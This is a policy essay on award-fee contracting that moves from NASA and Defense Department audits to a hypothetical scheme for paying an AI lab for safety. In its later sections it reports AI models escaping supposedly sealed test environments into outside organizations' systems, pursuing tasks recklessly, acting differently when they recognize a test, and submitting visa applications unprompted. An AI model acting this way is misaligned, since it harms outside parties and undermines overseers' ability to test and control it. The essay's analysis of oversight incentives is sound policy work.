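The Space Launch System, NASA's heavy rocket for sending astronauts beyond Earth orbit, is a better test of the reforms. Boeing began work on the core stages, the rocket's main lower section, under a 2012 contract change, and NASA scored the work on the new government-wide scale. NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of the Space Launch System Stages Contract* (2018) compares the board's scores with those the auditors would have given under the same criteria.

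| Evaluation period | NASA's score | Main award fee paid | Problems in the period | Inspector general's score | Fee questioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2012 to Sept. 2013 | 92 | $46.4 million | None substantial | 92 | None |
| Oct. 2013 to June 2014 | 93 | $60.5 million | None substantial | 93 | None |
| July 2014 to Feb. 2015 | 79 | $39.5 million | $118 million in unapproved spending changes; misaligned welding machine | 50 | $14.5 million |
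| March to Oct. 2015 | 90 | $35.5 million | Trouble with electronics and insulation; too few qualified technicians | 75 | $5.9 million |
| Nov. 2015 to Sept. 2016 | 93 | $16.4 million | $202 million overrun; weak welds | 50 | $7.6 million |
| Oct. 2016 to Sept. 2017 | 86 | $24.4 million | Overrun above 10 percent of the year's plan; delivery 14 months later | Below 50 | $24.4 million |

By late 2018, delivery of the first core stage had slipped by two and a half years, and the auditors projected that NASA would spend at least $8.9 billion on the contract by 2021, double the original plan. They blamed Boeing for most of this. NASA had nevertheless paid the company $265 million in award fees, 89 percent of the amount available. The new scale also gave some scores more flattering labels. Boeing's score of 79 in the third period was "very good" on the new scale but would have been "good" on NASA's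 old one.

Boeing scored 93 in the fifth period, during which NASA added about $1 billion to the contract and delayed the launch date by seven months. The board may have judged the company against the revised plan, but the auditors did not establish this.

Under the inspector general's scores, Boeing would still have earned about 69 percent of the main award fee, partly because the first two periods, which had the largest pools, went well. From July 2014 to September 2017, the company did not earn about $20 million of this fee and overspent by roughly $375 million. It therefore lost about five cents in fee for each dollar it overspent, compared with 20 cents under the 80/20 formula in the opening example.

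#### Why the scores stayed high

Senior NASA officials said the rocket was the largest launch system ever built and much of the work was being done for the first time. They had given Boeing credit for solving problems, its management's response to challenges, and its support of small businesses. They also noted that NASA had taken part in technical decisions. Boeing blamed the first delays on a lack of money, but the auditors found that in 2015 it had received only $53 million less than it requested, and in 2016 about $200 million more than NASA thought it needed.

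The officials' reasons might justify some leniency, but a rating of "excellent" was supposed to mean a contractor had exceeded almost all its targets. The board was also poorly placed to be strict. The rocket's program manager chaired it, and the rocket's chief engineer was a member. The monitors had instructions to list Boeing's strengths and weaknesses without rating them, so the contract's NASA supervisor and the contracting officer were the main people proposing scores. Officials who managed the board's work agreed with the auditors that this was a problem, but NASA rejected the recommendation to have the monitors resume giving ratings.

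From 2016, the same contract also let Boeing earn a fee that did not depend on the board, for reaching milestones by set dates. By August 2018 it had met four of nine and earned $6.5 million of $19 million, or 34 percent. The comparison with the board's 89 percent is imperfect, because the periods differ and partly met milestones earned nothing. But schedule was one of the things the board was supposed to judge, and those reasons alone probably don't explain so large a difference.

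NASA could not recover the nearly $64 million that the inspector general questioned, including $11.2 million from a second award fee that largely duplicated the first. NASA was buying rocket stages but had classified the contract as one for services, and evaluations of services are final. Officials had expected this classification to reduce the fee, because other space programs had ended with high final scores. The inspector general criticized NASA for giving up the chance to lower fees in a final evaluation, although in 2013 he had criticized final evaluations for raising them. A final evaluation that could only reduce the fee, one of the options he suggested in 2013, would address both complaints.

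#### Engines and the upper stage

The power to revise fees did not guarantee strict ratings either. Aerojet Rocketdyne had a contract to adapt 16 engines for the rocket and finished five. In a 2023 audit, NASA OIG reported that NASA had rated the company "very good" and moved the other 11 engines to a different contract. The auditors questioned $19.8 million in award fees for the unfinished engines. They also recommended that NASA pay no further fee for completing them, and NASA agreed, according to SpaceRef. This would keep NASA from paying a second fee for the same engines, but it would not recover the fees already paid.

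Boeing's next task was a more powerful upper stage. NASA OIG (2024) found that the stage's cost had grown from $962 million to more than $2 billion through 2025. The auditors expected it to total nearly $2.8 billion through 2028, and delivery had slipped from February 2021 to April 2027, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *NASA OIG Critical of Boeing in New Report*.

The inspector general wanted NASA to fine Boeing for repeatedly failing to meet quality-control standards. NASA declined and said it would rely on the contract's award-fee provisions instead, according to Flying's *NASA Investigation Finds Boeing Hindering Americans' Return to Moon*. The inspector general disagreed. On the core stages, the award-fee board had withheld only 11 percent of the fee over five years, so Boeing had little reason to expect a severe penalty through those provisions.

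### Better files at the Defense Department

DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Oversight of Cost-Plus-Award-Fee Contracts* (2024) was more favorable to the Defense Department. The auditors reviewed 27 of the 52 award-fee contracts that the department said it had signed in fiscal years 2019 through 2021. These 27 were worth $31.8 billion but were not a statistical sample, so the results cannot be projected to the others. Contractors had already received award fees on 21 of them, and officials had properly justified the fees on 18 of those.

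The three exceptions failed in different ways. On an Army contract, officials paid an average base fee of about 7 percent when the plan allowed 2 percent, and paid award fees on costs that did not qualify. The contracting officer had used a spreadsheet inherited from a predecessor. The overpayment was at least $872,309, and the Army agreed to recalculate the fees and try to recover the money.

At the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, a contractor worked for more than six months without an approved award-fee plan and received the full fee of almost $2 million. The auditors had no criteria to apply afterwards, so they could not determine what the fee should have been.

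In the third case, an evaluation board at the Air Force's space systems center rated a contractor "unsatisfactory" and recommended no fee. The fee-determining official thought the contractor deserved some fee and raised the rating to "satisfactory", which paid 50 percent, or $187,160. The official had the authority to change the rating but did not adequately document the reasons. The Air Force later reviewed the decision, found it appropriate and added documents to support it. The rule against paying for unsatisfactory work did not prevent the payment, because the official could change the rating.

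The auditors found administrative failings on 21 of the 27 contracts. On 14 contracts, contractors received their ratings more than 45 days after the period ended. One shipyard contractor waited 234 days and was about a year into work on the next ship when its rating arrived, too late to influence much of that work. The Navy said it had spent more than 200 days waiting for the contractor's cost data.

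On ten contracts, officials had held back less than 40 percent of the award-fee pool for the final evaluation without the required waiver. Some did not know about the requirement, which was more than a decade old. On one Army contract, officials had held back only 9.7 percent. These mistakes reduced the amount of money that depended on the finished work.

The auditors checked whether the files supported the fees, not whether the contractors had done good work, so a board could give a generous score and still pass if it explained the score at length.

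### How far the reforms worked

The clearest improvement was in the written scales. Before the reforms, 13 of 24 Transportation Department contracts allowed an award fee for below-average work, and one allowed 70 percent of the pool for poor work. In the 2024 defense sample, 22 of 27 contracts used the required percentages. The exceptions included a Defense Threat Reduction Agency scale that could pay as little as 75 percent for "excellent" work, below the regulation's minimum of 91 percent.

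Rollover also declined sharply. GAO had already credited limits on rollover with large savings, and the 2024 defense auditors did not report it among the failings. NASA's final evaluation of hardware is the disputed exception.

Documentation probably improved too. Files supported the fees on two of 22 contracts at Transportation and on 18 of 21 at Defense. But these figures are hard to compare, because the departments are different and the Transportation auditors demanded detailed reasons from individual monitors, while the Defense auditors looked at the whole file.

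There is no sign that scores have generally fallen. The 89 percent that Boeing received after the reforms is close to GAO's earlier medians, and Exchange Monitor reported that most fiscal 2025 fees at the nuclear-security agency were near or above 90 percent. The new scale was supposed to reserve such payments for contractors that exceeded most of their objectives. Either contractors now do so routinely, or boards are giving the same scores as before under the new definitions. Boeing's contract supports the second explanation, because auditors using the same criteria scored it about 20 points lower. But the auditors chose a rocket program in serious trouble, and the gap on an ordinary contract could be much smaller.

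Nobody can calculate a reliable current median for the Defense Department. One of its databases records only one type per contract and omitted $15.2 million in award fees on a contract it listed under another type. A second showed a possible fee of $120 million for each of four items whose true values ranged from about $49,000 to $3.2 million. When Congress asked about fees paid to contractors with documented performance problems, officials had to collect the figures by hand and missed the deadline.

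None of these audits shows that award fees improved the work. The Department of Transportation told its inspector general that the required evaluations were difficult without a control group. The Defense Department agreed in 2024 to collect better data, but said that each contract was unique and that officials had to judge effectiveness case by case. It did not explain how they would do so, and the auditors left the recommendation unresolved.

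## Paying an AI lab for safety on a panel's judgement

Suppose a government sets up a public project to build the most advanced AI and hires a private lab to do the work under a cost-plus contract with an award fee. Part of the fee depends on how safely the lab has worked, and a panel of experts acts as the evaluation board.

Several recent papers propose or examine such a public project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies train the most capable models through a public-private partnership. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers the US government taking direct control of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at all kinds of thinking. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favors an international project,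 but lists bureaucracy and falling behind competitors among the risks.

The idea of paying the lab through an award fee is extrapolated from the audits, not taken from these proposals. The extrapolation is not a large one, because the US Energy Department already hires contractors to run its nuclear weapons laboratories and sets their fees by annual evaluation.

### How outsiders judge labs now

The nearest thing to a panel's score is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. For the summer 2026 edition, six academics and the founder of a youth campaign graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. They used published documents and the companies' survey answers, with a cutoff of June 3, 2026. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators and assigned a letter grade for each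 domain. The institute averaged the grades and kept individual reviewers' grades confidential.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came first with 2.66 out of 4, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). No company scored above a C- in existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of far more capable systems.

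If converted to shares of a fee pool, those three scores would pay 67, 57 and 50 percent, whereas contractors in GAO's audits typically earned about 90 percent. The conversion is crude because the reviewers were not deciding anyone's pay, and the institute wants the grades to put pressure on companies. Still, the index shows that experts who do not depend on a program's success are willing to give scores in the lower half of a scale.

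A lab could reasonably object to being paid on such grades. The index relies heavily on what companies publish, so it may reward good documentation more than safe models. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of the eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition. A company that receives a C also cannot tell whether the seven reviewers agreed or disagreed. One of them, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous" in a statement published with the grades, and a lab's lawyers would cite that statement as an objection if $100 million depended on his vote.

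METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, works from much better evidence. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR found the evidence reasonably complete and thought Anthropic's redactions in the public version were justified on balance. Both the report and the review went through several revisions.

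Later reviews were more critical. In March 2026, METR (2026) found weak reasoning in several places in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It also thought the safety test results might be less reliable because the model could recognize that it was being tested. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support the argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. An updated version of the review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, kept that conclusion. The risk may well have been low anyway, but a panel would be scoring the lab's argument that it was.

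METR also ran a pilot assessment across Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published it as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. All of this depended on companies agreeing to take part. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a trust that helps oversee Anthropic had the power to request an outside review but had not used it when the company published another risk report in August.

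The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, 2026, is supposed to make outside review routine. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Under the accord, as described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duties.

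*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates the companies later agreed on. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to hold the board committee meeting by the same date, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

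Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is correct. A lab could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to the parts it expects to pass. The accord's auditors will work for the companies they audit, whereas an award-fee board at least works for the customer.

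### What $5 billion a year would put at stake

Suppose the public project pays a lab $5 billion a year in costs, with a fee pool of 10 percent, or $500 million. The award-fee plan gives safety 30 percent of the weight, which makes $150 million a year available for it. That sounds like a serious incentive. But if the panel behaves like most award-fee boards and keeps its scores between 85 and 100, the amount that depends on performance is

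$5 billion × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.15 = $22.5 million

This is 0.45 percent of what the lab spends. A lab that usually scores 93 could gain at most $10.5 million a year by earning a perfect score.

The other 70 percent of the pool weakens the safety incentive further. Each point on safety is worth $1.5 million a year, while each point on everything else, such as capability and schedule, is worth $3.5 million. Suppose the managers can skip a round of safety testing and finish a model early, losing five points on safety and gaining three elsewhere. The lab loses $7.5 million and gains $10.5 million, so it earns $3 million more by skipping the tests.

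Because its costs are repaid, the lab saves no money by hiring fewer safety researchers. But it does save time, computing power and the attention of its best people, which it could use on commercial products. If a model built partly on the project's work reached customers a month sooner, and that month brought in $50 million of profit, the lab would gain more than twice the whole safety range. Defense contractors seldom had an outside market like this for a bomber or a missile-warning satellite.

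Doubling the weight on safety to 60 percent would raise the range to $45 million. Keeping the current weights but getting the panel to use scores from 50 to 100 would raise it to $75 million. The second change is harder, because the project can write a new weight into the plan in an afternoon but would need panel members willing to give the lower scores.

### Scoring what the panel can see

Severe failures are rare, so results are a poor guide to how safe a lab is. Suppose a careful lab has a 2 percent chance of a severe failure in any half-year and a careless lab has a 6 percent chance. The careful lab has an 82 percent chance of getting through five years without a failure (0.98¹⁰), and the careless lab has a 54 percent chance (0.94¹⁰). A clean five-year record raises the odds that a lab is the careful one by a factor of only about 1.5. A panel that began with even odds would be about 60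 percent confident that the lab was careful after ten half-yearly reviews without a failure.

Because a panel could learn so little from results, it would probably score what it can observe, such as plans, staffing and how quickly the lab answers questions. The accord already sets deadlines for observable steps like these. A company can meet all five by forming a team, hiring a firm, announcing a timeline, adopting standards and holding a meeting, and then release a dangerous model in February. These are reasonable first steps for a new program, but they resemble the criteria in the Navy shipbuilding contract that based half its award fee on management, including the on-time delivery of data.

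Scoring a lab against its own plans also lets it raise its score by promising less. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Future of Life Institute and Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. A lab may have honest reasons to revise such a pledge, for instance that pausing alone would only hand the lead to a less careful competitor. But if the panel measured compliance with the lab's own policy, the lab would still score higher after weakening it. The F/A-22 program's 14 new baselines similarly made the contractor look better to anyone who compared its performance with the latest plan.

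A long list of criteria would dilute serious failures, as such lists usually do. If the plan weighted the index's 37 indicators equally, a lab that scored 93 on 36 of them and zero on keeping the model from escaping its test environment would lose about 2.5 points. That would cost it $1.9 million of the $75 million safety pool for a half-year.

The panel's hardest problem might be getting information. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases in which a model had reached the internet during tests that were supposed to be sealed off. According to Anthropic, the wider of its two searches covered about 481 million transcripts of models' reasoning and actions. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. At ten minutes per transcript, a person would need more than 750 years of full-time work to review the flagged ones. A panel could not repeat the search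 by hand, so it would have to trust the lab's search, which in this case meant trusting the lab's own AI model to report on other versions of itself. The earlier, smaller search had missed a set of transcripts that contained another incident.

Defense boards also depended on contractors' data, but they could eventually see whether a missile hit its target. An AI panel may have to wait longer for a comparable result and would then need specialists to explain it.

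### Few experts and one supplier

People who can judge the safety of an advanced model have usually worked at a lab, hope to work at one, or need a lab's permission to study its systems. The review of Anthropic's test incidents shows how close these ties can get. Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environments, was one party to the misunderstanding that left them connected to the internet. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it conducted the review with Irregular. This was a sensible way to find out what had happened, since nobody knew the environments better, but it would be a poor way to decide who should lose money.

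An outside reviewer has a less obvious conflict of interest. METR depends on companies for access to confidential material, and a company that disliked a review could decline to take part in the next one. The harsh verdict of May 2026 suggests that this risk has not deterred METR. Panel members with careers to protect might be more hesitant to criticize a company, especially if only three or four companies in the world could employ them.

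The project would also find it hard to give its only supplier a low score. Forethought counts a greater chance of a monopoly on AGI as an advantage over regulated private development, because it could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with risks. But a monopoly also leaves the customer with no other supplier. Officials who gave the lab a failing score would have to tell their government that an unsafe lab was running the national AI project and that nobody else could take over. NASA was in a similar position with Boeing's rocket stages and declined to fine the company, despite repeated quality failures.

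Having two labs on the same government project would give officials a real alternative, and the prospect of more work would probably motivate the labs more than a few percentage points of fee. But competing for the larger share of the work might lead the labs to race each other, which the project was partly meant to reduce.

### Two panels and the same half-year

Anthropic's incidents are a useful test because the company published so much about them. It began checking its records on July 23, 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models working on hacking exercises had entered the real systems of outside organizations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic stopped all such tests on July 23, notified the organizations on July 27, and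 published an account on July 30. It had trouble reaching one organization, and the two it had reached had not noticed anything.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as it should). In September it revised that view, saying the models had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that the targets were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. It also reported a fourth incident, from January, and admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

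Suppose two panels score the lab's performance from July to December 2026 and agree on every fact. Both give the lab 40 for preventing the incidents, 90 for investigating and correcting them, and 95 for disclosing them. These scores are invented, but reasonable people could give them. The panels differ only in how much weight they give each score.

| How the panel reads the award-fee plan | Prevention | Correction | Disclosure | Score | Fee from $75 million |
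|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response matters most | 20% | 40% | 40% | 82 | $61.5 million |
| Prevention matters most | 60% | 20% | 20% | 61 | $45.8 million |
| Only conduct in this half-year counts | 0% | 50% | 50% | 92.5 | $69.4 million |

The first panel might argue that the lab controls its own response much more than it controls a partner's network settings, and that rewarding openness will bring more of it. The second might say that safety work is meant to keep a model from breaking into strangers' computers, and that a good apology can't undo a break-in. I don't expect a longer award-fee plan to settle this disagreement. Before the half-year starts, the project has to decide whether it is paying for a good response or for preventing break-ins.

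The last row is included because the failures happened in one period and were discovered in another. The fourth incident happened in January, and the earliest of the other three in April. A panel that met in early July would have scored the first half of the year without knowing about any of them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers didn't know about them either. At least two of the incidents had already happened when the index stopped collecting evidence on June 3, and Anthropic received the highest grade.

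The panels would also disagree about progress in the later half-year. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. A panel could call this a large improvement or call 30 percent appalling. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes other changes the company made in the month after the first disclosure. A panel that valued responsiveness would surely reward them.

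### Tests with pass marks

Making part of the fee depend on tests that an independent body runs would limit the panel's discretion. When the Joint Strike Fighter program moved part of its fee to measurable criteria, the contractor's scores fell.

Someone still has to choose the pass mark. In the simulation just described, a limit of 50 percent would pass the two newer models and a limit of 10 percent would fail them. Very rare failures also take many test runs to rule out. If a model behaves safely in all of *n* independent runs, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3 / *n*. The tester therefore needs about 30,000 runs without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 runs. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took between 10 and 34 hours. At 10 hours each, 30,000 runs would take 300,000 hours.

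Unlike missiles, models can also recognize a test and behave differently, a problem defense programs never faced. This was METR's main worry about the sabotage report. Anthropic's simulation had the opposite problem. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result might make them look worse than they would be in reality.

Labs would soon train their models for a published test. Anthropic has added exercises resembling the incidents to its pre-release checks, and future models will presumably do better on them. That improvement would be useful, but it would be little evidence of how a model would behave in a situation nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. An independent body could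 keep some tests secret and replace them often, but a lab might then object that it lost $20 million on a test it was not allowed to see.

### A floor for safety and no second chances

The federal ban on paying for unsatisfactory work applies only to overall performance, so it would not protect safety in this example. A lab that scored 30 on safety and 93 on everything else would score 74 overall and could still collect about $370 million of the year's $500 million. The project could set a separate floor for safety, so that a lab scoring below 50 on it forfeits the entire safety pool, or the whole fee in a very bad case.

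Officials can get around a floor by scoring a poor performer just high enough to be paid. At the border agency, evaluators who called a contractor's conduct egregious gave it the lowest score that still earned a fee. With a safety floor of 50, the point that cleared the floor would be worth $37.5 million in a half-year, and a panel judging an indispensable lab would find reasons to give it a 52. The contract could remove that choice by making particular events, such as unauthorized access to an outside system, trigger the loss automatically. But that rule would have treated all four of Anthropic's incidents alike, including one in which the model stopped once it identified its target as real. It would also have penalized the lab for a mistake that it shared with its testing partner.

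A ban on second chances is easier to defend. If the lab could win back its lost safety fee in the next half-year, the $22.5 million at stake would shrink further, as the amount at stake did on defense contracts that used rollover. The usual objection to a ban is that the customer loses leverage over a lab with no fee left to recover. But the customer in an AI project should not rely on a fee to get a dangerous fault fixed. It can make the repair a condition for continuing to train or use the model, provided that officials are willing to stop work on their most important program.

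The ban should still let a reviewer who found a lab's argument weak change that assessment if better data about the same period arrives a month later. This is different from letting the lab make up for one failure with an unrelated success. A revised assessment need not be more favorable. METR, for example, updated its May review and still found the argument inadequate.

### Recovering fee when faults surface late

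Since faults may take months or years to appear, the project could keep part of each payment in reserve. Suppose it holds back half of the safety fee for three years. A lab that scores 93 each year earns $139.5 million a year for safety, of which about $70 million goes into the reserve. After three years the reserve contains about $209 million. If a serious fault were found then, the lab could lose more than nine times the $22.5 million difference in fees between the highest and lowest ordinary scores. This incentive would not require the panel to give low scores for ordinary work or anyone to ask for a refund.

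This is probably the best option for failures that are rare and appear late. A lab would object to waiting years for profit on finished work, and would likely ask for a larger pool in exchange. It might also argue, perhaps correctly, that the fault came from something the government insisted on, or that it had met every standard known at the time. The managers who made the bad decision may have left by then, and they would keep their bonuses unless the lab had tied those to the reserve too.

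The lab is the party most likely to discover its own faults, and with the reserve, each discovery could cost it a very large sum. The scores alone would create the same problem to a smaller degree.

### Whether penalties would discourage disclosure

Anthropic found all four incidents itself, and if it hadn't searched, perhaps nobody would have connected them to Claude. The most serious objection to strict scoring is that a payment scheme that makes such a search expensive could leave the public less safe than no scheme at all.

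The size of the effect depends on how likely outsiders are to find the fault. Suppose that a lab loses *D* if it reports a fault. If it stays silent, outsiders discover the fault with probability *p*, and the lab then loses *H*. A lab that cared only about the fee would report when

D < p × H

Suppose the panel takes 20 points off for the fault, costing the lab $15 million in a half-year, and outsiders have a 10 percent chance of finding it. The penalty for concealment must exceed $150 million, which is the entire annual safety pool. The contract can allow a larger penalty by putting the rest of the fee or future work at risk.

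A lab can avoid even that penalty by never searching for faults, because it then has nothing to conceal. Its expected loss is 10 percent of $15 million, or $1.5 million. If it finds a fault and reports it, it loses the full $15 million. To give the lab a financial reason to search, the panel would have to cut the deduction for a self-reported fault below $1.5 million, a tenth of what it deducts when somebody else finds the fault.

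The same arithmetic applies to how a lab explains a fault. In July Anthropic favored an operational explanation, and in September published a less flattering one. If a panel had given "operational failure" 20 more points than "misalignment", the correction would have cost the company $15 million. The risk of a customer deducting money would also deter most companies from writing what Anthropic wrote in July, that it was treating the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone, following the custom of reviewing accidents without assigning blame.

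Labs care about more than the fee. Anthropic disclosed the incidents when no fee was at stake, and its reputation, its legal position and its employees' consciences would still matter under an award-fee contract. Nobody has measured how much a penalty would weaken those motives in an AI lab. The contract might even help a safety team that wanted to publish, if it paid for candor.

Officials can also penalize silence without punishing labs for reporting. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the leaders of the White House task force on AI told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The task force also planned a system for labs to give early warning of breaches and other problems. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) says the leaders'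 message followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, and describes it as an instruction to report rogue behavior and fix it at once. The message's stated targets, lateness and inaction, are the right ones, but a company that has just been rebuked in public may not distinguish this from being punished for reporting.

This suggests that an award-fee panel should deduct little for a fault that the lab finds, reports promptly and repairs, and a great deal for one that the panel's own investigators find. The project would then have to pay for investigators with real access, because the arrangement depends on a high chance of their finding faults the lab doesn't report. A lab that kept having serious incidents and kept reporting them would still earn nearly its full fee. The panel could make the full deduction when the same kind of fault returns after a supposed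 repair, but the lab would then have a reason to hide the recurrence.

### Publishing the scores

Outsiders learned how generous award-fee boards had been only because auditors collected the numbers. An AI project could publish its safety score for each half-year, with the reasons, as the Energy Department's Office of Science does for the laboratories it oversees. Researchers could then compare each score with whatever later went wrong. The Future of Life Institute also uses publicity about companies' practices to push them toward higher standards.

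In August 2026 the White House declined to release a framework for evaluating AI models, which it had reviewed with several companies, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Tech Policy Press writes that the administration has also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which assesses models for the government, to stop issuing public reports on them. Tech Policy Press argues that a developer cannot challenge a decision it does not understand, and should receive a written explanation and be able to appeal to a different authority.

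A detailed account of how a model evaded its controls could help someone repeat it, which is a good reason for secrecy. METR's review of the 2025 sabotage report offers a partial solution, in which an outsider read the full text and told the public whether the omissions were justified. A panel could publish its score and general reasons immediately and have an outsider check the rest in the same way.

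Publishing the scores may also push them up. The project office can use a low score privately to manage the contractor, but officials might award an 88 to avoid the political trouble of a low score appearing in the newspapers. Secrecy would make it easier for officials to be either severe or lenient, and judging by the audits, leniency is more likely.

### A panel outside the project office

The accord's auditors answer to the lab, and an ordinary award-fee board would answer to the project. A panel of outsiders would answer to neither if another body, such as a legislature's audit office, appointed and paid its members. The panel could bar anyone who had recent income from the lab or planned to work there. It would resemble the central board that Scherer proposed in 1964, which agencies mostly did not create.

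Outsiders know less, and the contract would have to make up for that. METR's agreement with Anthropic on the 2026 incidents covers transcripts from outside the period in question and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended by mutual agreement. An award-fee contract could make such access a permanent obligation, so the lab could not end it after a bad review. An investigation on this scale would cost far more than the $50,000 that NASA's inspector general estimated for an ordinary evaluation. The project might easily spend more on judging the lab than the $22.5 million that depends on the judgment, though it would want most of this information anyway.

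Strict rules on independence would shrink an already small pool of qualified panelists. A panel without recent lab experience may miss things that an insider would spot quickly, but if lab veterans can serve, some of them will be judging former colleagues. A mixed panel seems the least bad choice, with insiders explaining the evidence and people from fields such as nuclear safety or financial auditing holding a majority of the votes.

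A panel independent of the lab can also give uninformative scores. In the index's existential-safety domain, most companies received a D or lower. The reviewers may be right about all of them, but a lab that improved from poor to mediocre would barely see its grade change, and on a fee scale that pays nothing below 50 it would earn nothing either way. Severe critics could bunch scores near the bottom as lenient boards bunched them near the top, and the lab would probably start looking for a less demanding customer.
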